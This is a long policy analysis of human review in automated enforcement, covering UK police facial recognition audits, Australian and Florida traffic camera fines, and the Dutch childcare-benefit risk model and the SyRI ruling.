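The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has been auditing how police forces use facial recognition. Police Professional's *ICO steps up scrutiny of police use of FRT* reports that the first audit, of the South Wales and Gwent forces, found that they had human oversight. In March 2026, the ICO described two more audits in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*. It examined retrospective searches at Leicestershire Police. Essex Police had paused live facial recognition before the auditors arrived because the force had identified possible problems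 with accuracy and bias.

By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces. It found that they complied unevenly with data protection law and still needed to make significant improvements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. Compliance was better for live facial recognition than for retrospective searches. One likely reason is that forces plan live operations in advance and carry them out in public, whereas an investigator can request a search of stored images on any working day. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO also wants clear senior oversight of the staff who use the technology.

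The ICO's praise for human oversight in South Wales and Gwent is compatible with the inspectors' criticism. Police Professional explains that the ICO's audits cover governance and the handling of personal information, such as training, retention and risk assessments, but don't assess the technology in detail. An auditor can therefore confirm that a force requires someone to check each match, but may not learn how many wrong matches that person accepts.

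### Live alerts and the decision to approach

When police search stored images, a person becomes a suspect because of the match. With live facial recognition, the police have already decided whom to look for and put that person on a watchlist. If a court has issued an arrest warrant, the grounds for arrest exist before the person walks past the camera, and the police only need to establish that they have found the right person.

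After an operator has checked the alert, the officer on the street can check the person's identity without relying on their face, by asking for a name, looking at a document or checking fingerprints. A match that a careful operator has confirmed can therefore justify a short conversation in the street, though it would be a poor reason to arrest someone at home. A wrong stop still matters to the person stopped, especially if several officers surround them or they can't prove who they are.

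Even a correct match may justify no more than a conversation with the person. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or notification rules, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Police had apparently identified the other 79 correctly but had no grounds to arrest them that day.

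Police forces also use a handheld version, in which an officer photographs someone and searches for their face. The officer chooses whom to scan, so there is a human decision before the match as well as after it. In South Wales, people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those selected for such checks in 2025 but about 7% of the population, according to figures reported by Bot Mutiny. This imbalance may have several causes, including where officers patrol, and even perfectly accurate software would not correct it.

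### What changed in London after 2019

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed how operators checked matches during six of the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition trials, and published their findings in 2019. Of the 42 alerts the researchers analysed, operators judged 16 not credible and 26 credible enough to act on. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. The match was wrong for 14 of the people stopped and right for eight.

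The force's figures for the year to September 2025 look completely different.

| | Six trials observed by Essex | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong alerts that led to no stop | 16 (if the operators were right) | 4 |
| People stopped because of a wrong alert | 14 | 6 |
| Correct identifications | 8 people stopped | 962 arrests |

Nearly two-thirds of the people stopped in the trials were the wrong person, compared with fewer than 1% in the later year if each arrest that year followed a correct alert. The force compiled the later figures itself, whereas outside researchers were present at the trials, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

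Most of the improvement seems to have come from the software. In 2019 the Metropolitan Police put its rate of false alerts at about one for every 1,000 faces, and by 2025 it was about one for every 300,000. Other forces now report similar results. Bot Mutiny reports that police in a five-month trial in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces and counted nine incorrect alerts, about one for every 150,000. Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, disputes how the police calculated the error rate.

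There is much less evidence that the human check has improved. In the Essex trials, operators prevented at most 16 of 30 known false alerts (53%) from leading to a stop. In the later year, the figure was four out of ten. These numbers are far too small to prove that reviewers have got worse, and officers may have had other reasons for not stopping the four people. But they don't support the idea that London's low error rate is due to careful reviewers.

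Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene": officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a reason not to. This habit does little harm when 99% of alerts are correct. It could do a lot of harm if a force lengthened its watchlist or lowered its match threshold and wrong alerts became more common, because officers would be used to trusting the software.

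### The British government's plan

On 4 November 2026, a week before the inspectors reported, the British government announced that it would legislate. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), a response to a public consultation, promises a statutory framework with specific powers and obligations for police and other public bodies that use facial recognition and similar technologies. A single independent body would take over and expand the work of the existing oversight roles.

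According to the Home Office's announcement, the new body would help develop a legal code of practice and could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Developers or police would have to submit systems to independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The law would allow police to use facial recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present. Forces should be able to start using a new algorithm for stored images in 2027. The Home Office describes it as highly accurate and free of bias.

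William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supports the direction of the plan but finds that it lacks detail. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomes the oversight body's compliance powers and says he has seen forces run live facial recognition in different ways. He asks which safeguards Parliament will write into the law and which it will leave to the code, how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, what meaningful oversight will look like in practice, and whether the new body will have enough money. The government intends to include the framework in a Police Reform Bill, which Webster had not seen when he made the statement.

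The announcement contains no rule on what officers need besides a match before they arrest someone, a gap that bears directly on wrongful arrests. A requirement to use facial recognition where wanted people may be present suits street cameras but makes little sense for searches of stored images, where the inspectors found officers treating matches as evidence. The code of practice could set out what else officers need before an arrest in half a page, using Detroit's settlement as a model.

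### Whether human checks already protect the public

The police are confident that their training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the bias that testers found in the database's algorithm, according to a government statement included with the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The government asked HMICFRS to carry out an inspection, which the National Police Chiefs' Council supported. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing quoted by the Home Office, also cites as a safeguard that a police officer makes the final decision.

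The police can also make a legal argument that a trained operator's opinion on a photograph should not need more corroboration than a tip from the public. An officer in England needs reasonable grounds for suspicion to make an arrest, which is much less than proof. Officers act on tips, and the operator's opinion may well be more reliable than an anonymous phone call if the photograph is clear.

How strongly an identification supports police action depends on how the name came up. A caller who says "that's my neighbour" knows a few hundred people, and it's unlikely that one of them is innocent but looks just like the culprit. A search of 16.5 million records is likely to include such a lookalike. A sharp image, a high score and a single candidate reduce the risk of a false match but don't remove it, and a blurred image with several candidates shouldn't justify an arrest by itself.

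Critics can now also cite the inspection report. Fussey, who has advised the police on facial recognition, told the Guardian that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, yet the inspectors found investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value, Bot Mutiny reports. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch fears that innocent people will face arrest for crimes in towns they have never visited.

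In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had failed in its duty to consider whether the technology might discriminate, according to Computer Weekly. The force had pointed out that officers checked every match. The judges agreed that this was an important safeguard but did not accept that it satisfied the duty, and they noted that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying someone.

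*Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police to use whether or not it is accurate. Better human review would not resolve this objection, because it concerns the power to identify anyone in a crowd. Gikay (2026), which favours regulation in its response to the British consultation, lists Fussey and Murray among those who have called for a moratorium.

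On wrongful arrests, the police have a fairly good case for live facial recognition as London uses it, though mainly because the software now makes so few mistakes. Their case is much weaker for stored images, where the safeguard is that an investigator must look for independent evidence. The inspectors found that some investigators did not know they had to do this.

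## Human review of camera fines issued in large numbers

Detectives are supposed to look for other evidence after a face match, but nobody does this for a camera fine. The photograph is usually the only evidence against the driver, so a careful human check of it is the driver's only protection before the notice goes out. A state that issues hundreds of thousands of fines a year has a reason to want that check done quickly.

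Review is nominal when a person approves each case but has no real chance to reach a different result. The reviewer may have only two seconds for each picture, or the picture may not show the detail that decides the case. Nominal and meaningful review look the same in the files, because both leave an employee's name next to the word "approved".

### What careful looking costs

Suppose a camera programme produces a million alerts a year. If a reviewer spends five seconds on each, the work takes about 1,400 hours. One full-time employee could do it, since a working year is perhaps 1,650 hours. At two minutes each, the work takes about 33,000 hours and needs about 20 full-time employees.

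A reviewer doesn't need two minutes to see that a driver's lap is empty, so it makes more sense to check quickly at first and slowly at the end, when few pictures are left. On Queensland's 2024 figures, the camera supplier's 2.7 million reviews would take a little over two staff posts at five seconds each. At two minutes a check, the revenue office's two rounds on 137,000 potential offences would take about 9,100 hours, or between five and six posts.

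If an hour of a reviewer's time costs the state 60 Australian dollars, those slow final checks cost less than $5 for each of the 114,000 fines issued. That is little compared with the $1,161 fine received by the Queensland driver whose phone was in a windscreen mount, so cost is a poor reason to rush the final check.

### From 31 million vehicles to 188,000 fines

Victoria, another Australian state, has more people review a picture before it leads to a fine than Queensland does. *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026), a report by the Victorian Auditor-General's Office, describes each stage. Cameras on trailers photograph every passing vehicle, and software run by a contractor, Jenoptik Australia, deletes the pictures that show no apparent offence. A Jenoptik employee first reviews the rest. A team leader checks that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera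 was in the right place. Two employees then judge each picture independently, and the team leader settles disagreements. Victoria Police then decide whether to issue a fine.

| Stage | Queensland, 2024 | Victoria, July 2023 to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed by software | 208.4 million assessments | 31.4 million vehicles |
| Sent to the company's reviewers | 2.7 million | about 4.6 million |
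| Sent to the revenue office or police | 137,000 | about 220,000 |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 188,493 |

The Queensland column counts assessments and the Victorian column counts vehicles, so the two are not exactly comparable. The Victorian software still sends a far larger share to human reviewers, about one vehicle in seven compared with one assessment in 77 in Queensland. In both states, the company's reviewers then reject about 95% of what they receive, and officials at the last stage reject roughly one case in six or seven.

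VAGO concluded that the Victorian process reduces the risk of wrong fines. Jenoptik's staff can reject a picture when they aren't sure what it shows. The company gave the auditors a photograph of a wallet as an example of something a reviewer might mistake for a phone. The police also bear the cost and risk of any court case, which gives them a reason to be careful.

The auditors were less satisfied with how the state checks its contractor. The justice department measures Jenoptik against 21 performance indicators, including how accurately it finds potential offences. For some indicators, the department relies on Jenoptik's own data without verifying it. Privacy rules make independent checking harder. Pictures that the software rejects must be deleted within 24 hours, and those that people reject within 30 days, or six months if the department needs them for monitoring. The department broke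 these limits partly because it had kept pictures to test the software's accuracy. The limits protect drivers, but they also mean that after a year there should be no rejected pictures left for anyone to check the reviewers' decisions against.

### New South Wales and the slipped seatbelt

New South Wales, Australia's most populous state, issued 126,728 camera-detected seatbelt fines in the year to June 2025, according to Xinhua's *Seatbelt fines issued in Australian state surge by over 2,000 pct* (2026). It issued about 130,000 more for phones, according to Collis's *AI road cameras rake in $100m as drivers fight fines* (2026). Phone offences have become rare there, with one fine for every 1,200 vehicles assessed, according to *World First Bidirectional Enforcement in New South Wales* (2026), an announcement by the state's camera supplier, Acusensus.

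Seatbelts are harder to judge. In 88% of the seatbelt cases, the person was wearing a belt, but incorrectly. According to the NSW Government's *Buckle up*, the lap belt has to sit low and firm across the hips, and the sash has to cross the chest and mid-shoulder. A missing belt is usually obvious, but whether a sash has slipped too far down the shoulder of someone in a thick coat is a matter of opinion, which the reviewer has to form from a still picture. The seatbelt fines suggest that applying transport legislation can require judgment, although one committee member called the legislation "very black and white" at a hearing on the Queensland audit, recorded in the Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025).

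Collis also reports that reviewers rejected about 16% of flagged seatbelt cases, with 72,104 of 85,328 resulting in fines. Those totals can't cover the whole year, because the same article reports more than 126,000 seatbelt fines for the year. The percentage is also close to the share that officials reject at the last stage in Queensland and Victoria, so it may leave out cases filtered out earlier. New South Wales has released no equivalent figure for phones.

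The state's transport agency has proposed dropping the human check, according to WhichCar, which cites Seven News. The proposal is part of the state's 2026 Road Safety Action Plan and had not yet gone to the government for discussion when WhichCar reported it. If reviewers reject 16% of seatbelt cases all year round, removing the human check would add about 24,000 seatbelt fines a year, worth about $10 million at $423 each. The agency could avoid many of these fines by raising the software's threshold, but the software would then miss more offences.

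### What an outsider can find out

The obvious figure to request from an authority is its rejection rate, the share of flagged images that reviewers reject. A rate near zero could mean that the software is very accurate or that the reviewers aren't checking carefully. The Australian rates are high enough to rule out reviewers who approve everything, but they don't show that reviewers catch the difficult cases. A reviewer could reject every image of an empty lap and still approve every image of a wallet mistaken for a phone.

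The errors that get through often reveal more about how carefully people checked the images. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* (2026) reports seatbelt fines issued for empty seats. If a person approved those fines, that person wasn't looking at the images. However, a wallet held at the angle of a phone could fool even a careful reviewer.

Victoria could also publish how often its two independent reviewers disagree. They ought to disagree fairly often over thousands of unclear images, so if they almost never do, one might be copying the other.

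In practice, outsiders can learn little about how camera fines are reviewed. In February 2025 Michael Berkman, a member of Queensland's parliament, asked the transport minister for the software's false positive and false negative rates, the share of fines that drivers contest, and the rules that the revenue office's reviewers apply. The answer, in the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 81* (2025), contains none of these and refers him to the Treasurer for the procedures. State auditors have examined the process in both Queensland and Victoria, so Avinash Singh, a defence lawyer quoted by carsales, overstates the problem when he says there is "no way of confirming" that a person has checked a fine. But a driver who receives a notice can't find out how long anyone studied the picture.

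In the first 13 months of Queensland's programme, the state issued 56,342 seatbelt fines, and drivers took about 1,265 of them to court, grouped into 953 cases. By early December 2022, according to the Queensland Parliament's *Question on Notice No. 1407* (2022), 347 cases had ended in a guilty verdict or plea and two in acquittal. Prosecutors had withdrawn another 335, nearly half of the finished cases.

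Prosecutors drop cases for many reasons, and some of these drivers may well have been guilty. Also, a Queensland officer needs only a reasonable belief to issue a fine, while a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. A reviewer can therefore follow the rules exactly and still approve a fine that would fail if the driver contested it in court.

### Errors that got past a person

In late 2023 a Dutch driver, Tim Hansen, received a €380 fine for holding a phone at the wheel. When he looked up the photograph, he saw himself scratching his head. Software had flagged the picture and a person had approved it. The reviewer could see a hand raised beside the head, as if holding a phone, but not the movement before and after that would have shown he was scratching. Still, no phone was visible, and a rule that doubtful pictures don't lead to fines should have spared Hansen an appeal.

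New York City's transit authority mounts cameras on buses to catch vehicles that block bus lanes and stops. In 2024 the system led to roughly 3,800 wrong tickets, hundreds of them for legally parked vehicles, even though city staff review the evidence before a ticket goes out. The reviewers could see the vehicle, its number plate and the kerb, but to spot the error they also needed to know the parking rules for that place and time. If the system's record of those rules is wrong and the sign is out of the picture, even a careful reviewer will approve the same mistake repeatedly. Faulty speed cameras in England and a confusing junction in Foshan, China, have also produced long runs of doubtful fines. Checking that the record is clear and accurate, as China's Article 41 requires, wouldn't necessarily stop such fines.

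Dutch cities use scan cars, which read the number plates of parked vehicles and compare them with a database of payments and permits. The Dutch data protection authority has criticised the wrong fines that result when this process misses relevant circumstances. For example, the driver may be unloading, which is often allowed without paying, or may have a disabled person's parking card behind the windscreen. A reviewer at a desk can see the car, the plate and the lack of a payment, but may not be able to make out the card or tell that the driver is unloading. A traffic warden on foot could look through the windscreen or wait five minutes to see whether someone is unloading.

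More review time would probably have helped Hansen, and it would certainly have helped the Queensland driver, whose phone was visible in its mount. It would have done little for the drivers in New York or the person with the sofa, because the reviewers in those cases needed information that wasn't in the picture. Without that information, their review was nominal no matter how long they looked.

### Who decides when a company sorts the pictures

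In Queensland and Victoria, officials see only the pictures that a contractor's staff pass on. Drivers in Florida argued in court that an arrangement like this lets the company decide who broke the law.

Florida allows a traffic officer to issue a ticket based on red-light camera pictures, and allows a city's agent to "review" the pictures first. The city of Hollywood hired American Traffic Solutions to do this. According to Midpage's summary of *City of Hollywood v. Eric Arem* (2014), the company sent material to an officer only after determining that there was a violation. The officer clicked "Accept", and the company printed and posted the notice. A state appeal court upheld the dismissal of Arem's ticket, holding that the city could not give the company unfettered discretion over which pictures the officer saw.

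Luis Torres Jimenez received his ticket in Aventura, a city that used the same company. He didn't deny that he had turned right on red where a sign forbade it. The county court dismissed the ticket because it considered itself bound by Arem's case, but in 2016 a different appeal court reversed that decision.

Aventura's written rules for the company specified, for example, that a car entered the junction when its front tyres crossed the painted stop line, not the crosswalk or the line of the kerb. The company had to send the police any picture that raised doubt or showed a situation the rules didn't cover. Each month it put about 5,000 pictures in the officers' queue and left out about 3,000. It gave a reason for each picture it left out, and a police sergeant periodically looked through those reasons. Officers approved only 65% to 70% of the pictures in their queue. In *State Ex Rel. City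 of Aventura v. Jimenez*, the appeal court called this "a full, professional review by an identified officer".

Florida's Supreme Court ruled in *Jimenez v. State* (2018, via Justia) that a city may let a company review and sort pictures under the city's written guidelines, provided that a trained officer then decides whether there is probable cause for a ticket. Three of the justices agreed with the result but thought the details of the arrangement didn't matter as long as only officers issued tickets.

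The outcomes differed partly because Aventura could point to its written rules, its policy on doubtful pictures and its officers' habit of declining to issue fines. But the judges also disagreed about the law. A third appeal court, ruling on Oldsmar's cameras, said it simply disagreed with the decision in Arem's case, so Hollywood might have won before other judges.

The three justices' test is easy to apply, but it cannot detect nominal review, because an officer who clicked "Accept" a thousand times an hour would pass it. The officers' rejection rate is much better evidence. They reject about a third of what the company sends them, so it is hard to say that they are just following the company. The rate would also matter under the European SCHUFA ruling, where the test is how strongly the final decision draws on an earlier one.

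The dispute over the company's discretion also concerned its decisions to leave pictures out, which do less harm than its decisions to send them on. When the company leaves a picture out, nobody gets a ticket. That may be unfair to a driver who gets one for the same manoeuvre, but an innocent driver can get a ticket only if the company sends a picture on and the officer approves it.

### The case for fewer people

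Jordan Blair Woods, an American law professor, argues in *Traffic Without the Police* (2021) that cities should move most traffic enforcement from the police to unarmed traffic agencies, with cameras handling part of it. A speed camera applies the same limit to every driver, whereas a police officer may let one driver go because he is polite and search another because he is black. Cameras also remove the roadside stop, which can be deadly. In 2016 a Minnesota police officer shot and killed Philando Castile after stopping his car over a broken brake light. A wrong fine in the post is annoying but doesn't put the driver's life at risk.

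This is a strong argument for cameras and fewer police officers, but not yet for removing reviewers, because a clerk who looks at a photograph doesn't stop anyone at the roadside. To justify removing reviewers as well, one has to show that they add too little to be worth keeping.

One argument against having a person check every fine is that a five-second check catches few of the difficult errors but lets the authority tell everyone that a human considered each case. Reviewers also bring back some of the inconsistency that cameras were supposed to remove, because two of them may disagree about the same photo of a slipped seatbelt sash. On this view, the authority could save the reviewers' wages and build an appeal that is easy and almost free for drivers. They would see the pictures on a web page, type an explanation in a box, and pay nothing until a person had answered.

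Such an appeal would have a large advantage over any check beforehand, because the driver knows things that a reviewer couldn't discover in an hour, such as that the black object was a glasses case or that there was a sofa. The official who reads the appeal also has a specific claim to test, which is easier than staying alert through a thousand similar photographs.

The claim that cameras treat drivers alike applies only to drivers who pass one, and people choose where the cameras go. Victoria Police marked 90% of the sites it recommended as having a history of relevant crashes, yet VAGO found no crash records for 15 of the 33 sites it sampled. In Chicago, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2022 that households in mostly black and Hispanic areas had received camera tickets at about twice the rate of those in white areas. Camera fines may also be a weaker deterrent. An evaluation of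 the Victorian programme found that they changed offenders' behaviour less than fines from police officers or court appearances did.

### People who pay without appealing

Western Australia is a good test of the argument for appeals because it has both human review and figures on appeals. At least two independent adjudicators review each flagged image before the state decides on a fine, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. In the first six months after the cameras went live in October 2025, the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines. Drivers appealed against 3,381 of them, and the authorities cancelled about 60% of those, according to Bunch's *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*.

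Appeals removed about 2,050 fines that two people had already approved. In many of these cases, the reviewers may have read the picture correctly. Freeman (2026), in *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, says that a significant number concerned passengers, including children and people with disabilities, who were allegedly wearing their belts incorrectly. A reviewer can see from the picture where the belt was, but not whether a child had wriggled out of it a minute earlier while the driver was watching the road.

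But drivers never challenged about 94% of the fines. The state's road safety minister, Reece Whitby, pointed out that the authorities had withdrawn fewer than 4% and said that "the vast majority of fines are accurate". He may be right, but the withdrawal rate doesn't show how many of the unchallenged fines were wrong. If a tenth of them were as weak as the cancelled ones, about 5,000 bad fines would remain, more than twice as many as were cancelled on appeal. The true share could be much smaller, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

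Suppose a hurried check catches a share c of the wrong alerts, and that without it a wrongly fined driver appeals with probability a and wins the appeal with probability s. Appeals correct more errors than the check only if a × s is greater than c. If one wrongly fined driver in five appeals and 90% of them win, appeals correct 18% of the errors, which is less than even a poor check that catches a quarter. For errors that don't show in the picture, c is close to zero, so almost any rate of successful appeals corrects more of them than a check does. An authority that wants to correct both the errors that show in the picture and those that don't therefore needs both checks and appeals.

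Defenders of appeals can fairly reply that they have in mind a cheaper process than the existing ones. In New South Wales, Singh told Collis, a driver who wants to challenge a detection has to choose a court hearing and should bring a lawyer. Most people would rather pay the $423 fine, even if the detection was wrong. A better appeal process would lead more drivers to challenge their fines, though it would probably still miss people who read the language poorly or assume the government must be right. An authority that plans to rely on appeals ought to set up this better process and measure who uses it before dismissing its human reviewers.

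Even a successful appeal corrects only one fine. By September 2026 police prosecutors in Western Australia had abandoned hundreds of contested camera cases because they saw "no reasonable prospect" of a conviction, according to Freeman, the opposition's road safety spokeswoman. She asked what the government would say to drivers who had simply paid. Although she has a political interest in the answer, it is the right question. If prosecutors conclude that a certain kind of picture can't prove the offence, the state could tell its reviewers to reject such pictures and refund everyone who paid because of one. The programme is growing, with four fixed cameras due to start issuing fines on 1 December. 6PR's *'Robodebt on wheels'* (2026) takes its title from a campaign group's description of the cameras. The comparison is partly unfair, because two people look at each picture, but it is fairer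 in that drivers have to get the mistake corrected when both reviewers are wrong.

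## Risk scores that choose whom to investigate

Authorities usually present fraud scores as a way of choosing whom to check, because a score, unlike a camera picture, doesn't show an offence. The software selects people, and an official then investigates and decides.

Agencies must select which cases to investigate when they don't have enough staff to check them all. Suppose a benefit office receives 50,000 claims and can check 500. If 4% of all claims contain a serious error, checking 500 at random will find about 20 of them. If staff instead check 500 claims chosen by a risk score, and 20% of those contain a serious error, they will find 100. They will also check 400 claims that have no serious error, compared with about 480 under random selection.

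Defenders of these systems also argue that a score can't penalise anyone, because an official still makes the decision. That is true only if the investigation itself does no harm, and the official knows why the software picked the case and can clear the person as easily as find against them.

The choice of whom to investigate affects who gets punished, even when every penalty is correct. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 claimants, with errors in 5% of claims in each. If the office checks 10% of the first group and 20% of the second, and its officials never make a mistake, they will penalise 50 people in the first group and 100 in the second. People in the second group are therefore twice as likely to be penalised for the same errors.

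The imbalance can also reinforce itself. If the office treats every unchecked claim as correct and trains new software on the results, the second group will appear to have an error rate of 1% and the first only 0.5%. An official reviewing a single file could not notice this. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes the same effect in policing, where officers who watch one neighbourhood more closely record more crime there.

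### When an investigation is itself a penalty

Some checks have no effect on the person being checked. An official compares a claimant's payslip with a tax record, finds that they match and closes the file, and the claimant never hears about it. Other checks harm people before an official reaches a decision. The British Home Office uses a tool to screen couples for sham marriages, and a "fail" triggers an investigation, according to Public Law Project's *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm*. A couple under investigation may have to wait 70 days to marry instead of 28. The drivers whom American police stopped because of their travel patterns were also harmed as soon as they were selected.

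For people on low incomes, the most harmful checks are those that stop payments during the check. A family that waits three months for rent money may lose its home, even if the official then finds nothing wrong and pays the full amount owed.

### How the Dutch childcare model worked

The Netherlands pays part of working parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the final amount afterwards, so parents may have to return money. From 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, used software called the risk classification model to look for incorrect applications.

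*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains how the tax office's model scored applications for childcare benefit. The tax office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model compared each new application with these examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery, and gave it a score between 0 and 1. Every month the 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. The tax office also said that officials in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8. Computers issued formal awards for most of the others without anyone looking at them.

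The head of the benefits department said the purpose was to catch mistakes before parents ran up large debts. That is a sensible aim in a scheme that pays first and checks later. But a high score could delay payment, and officials would usually ask the parents for documents.

The officials couldn't see which indicators had led the model to select a case. This makes it much harder to clear someone. If a neighbour reports that a child never goes to nursery, an official can call the nursery and settle the matter. An official who knows only that a file is among the 100 riskiest in the country has no particular suspicion to disprove, and can only keep looking through the file for something wrong.

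Investigators could often find something wrong with a family's claim. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' own contribution was enough for the tax office to reclaim everything it had paid.

The officials knew that the model had rated the file as risky, even though they couldn't see the indicators. Hiding the indicators arguably protected parents, because an official who didn't know that nationality had raised the score couldn't hold it against them. But to keep the rating itself from influencing officials, the tax office would also have had to hide which files were flagged, for example by mixing them with randomly chosen ones.

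### What nationality had to do with it

One of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model didn't use dual nationality, though accounts of the scandal often say it did. A Dutch citizen with a second passport counted as Dutch, and the model didn't distinguish between other nationalities. The tax office did unlawfully keep records of Dutch applicants' second nationalities, and its staff used nationality in separate investigations of organised fraud.

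The head of the benefits department said that being foreign could not produce a high score by itself, because an application had to score on several indicators. But it raised the score, which could be enough to send an application near the cut-off to an official. The tax office removed the nationality indicator in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

Nationality is relevant to childcare benefit because foreigners generally need lawful residence to receive it, but the model had no indicator for lawful residence. It scored a German nurse who was entitled to the benefit as riskier than an otherwise identical Dutch nurse. The regulator concluded that the tax office could have used less intrusive information and that the nationality indicator was discriminatory.

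In July 2017 the tax office told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that the tax office's answers had been incorrect or incomplete. A parent had little chance of getting a correct answer when the regulator couldn't get one for almost two years.

The regulator later fined the tax office €2.75 million. The regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said that unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks and other supervision.

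Income mattered as well. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* cites figures from the broadcaster RTL Nieuws showing that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with an income below €20,000. This may have an innocent explanation, because poorer parents receive larger benefits and mistakes in their applications cost the state more. But they were also the least able to cope with a delayed payment.

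### What happened to the families

Parents whom the tax office labelled as fraudsters often had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once. According to Amnesty International, if someone with a fraud label owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the office recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Two children in nursery could easily bring a family above these limits. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages broke up.

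Officials also had a reason to find against parents. The tax office had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its cost. An official helped to justify the programme by reclaiming €20,000 over a missing signature, but not by clearing a family.

In the Dutch system, every assumption behind the claim that the official was in charge was false. Selection could delay a family's money, officials didn't know why a family had been selected, and the rules and the budget made it easier to rule against people than to clear them.

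The model still can't have caused most of the harm. At 100 applications a month, it would have sent officials 8,400 cases in seven years, and some of those must have been repeat selections or real errors. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Many were suspected because of separate investigations into organised fraud, which often targeted a childcare agency and everyone who used it. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the scandal. If the model had been fairer but the rules had stayed the same, the tax office would still have ruined families, though different ones.

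The parliamentary inquiries mainly blamed people and laws. The first concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The second reported in 2024 that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights" (quoted in Dutch News, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

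The tax office also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, for which the regulator fined the finance ministry another €3.7 million, according to Dutch News (2022). The list contained unsubstantiated suspicions, and people on it couldn't find out why they were there. Being on the list also raised their risk scores for childcare benefit, according to a Politico article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. An official might take a high score as further evidence of fraud when it was high only because the same office had already listed the person on an unsubstantiated suspicion.

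The regulator said in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" and that government agencies still widely used ill-considered, discriminatory algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024). In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline in NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

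### SyRI and the right to know about a score

In February 2020, five months before the regulator's report, a court in The Hague stopped a different Dutch system because of the selection itself. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined several public bodies' records, such as those on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing, to find combinations that suggested fraud. It was used mostly in poor neighbourhoods. Analysts at the social affairs ministry examined the software's results and sent risk reports on selected people to the authorities, which could investigate them.

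The government argued that a risk report had no legal consequences, since an authority still had to investigate before cutting a benefit. The court accepted that a report was not a penalty but found that it significantly affected a person's private life. The authorities could keep the report for up to two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

The court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights because the system was not transparent or verifiable enough. The government had kept the risk indicators and the model secret so that fraudsters couldn't adapt to them. As a result, neither the judges nor the people SyRI had selected could check whether it discriminated against poor people or immigrants.

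The regulator in the childcare case examined the model and found a discriminatory indicator. The court in the SyRI case could rule against the government without finding one, because nobody outside the government could examine the system. The court left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Since the SCHUFA ruling, a claimant would have a better argument that it is, if authorities nearly always act on the reports.

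### A tool that asks for reasons only when officials disagree

The design of the screen may make one answer easier to give than the other, even for an official who knows why a case was selected and has no budget target. Britain's Home Office uses a tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), that recommends which cases officials should consider next and for what action. An official can accept or reject each recommendation.

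Officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to reverse a rejection than an acceptance, according to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*. The campaign group drew on manuals it obtained through freedom of information requests.

The time spent explaining rejected recommendations adds up. Suppose an official handles 60 recommendations a day and takes two minutes to write each explanation. Rejecting three of them adds six minutes to the day, and rejecting half adds an hour. An official with a backlog will notice the difference, particularly when either answer seems defensible.

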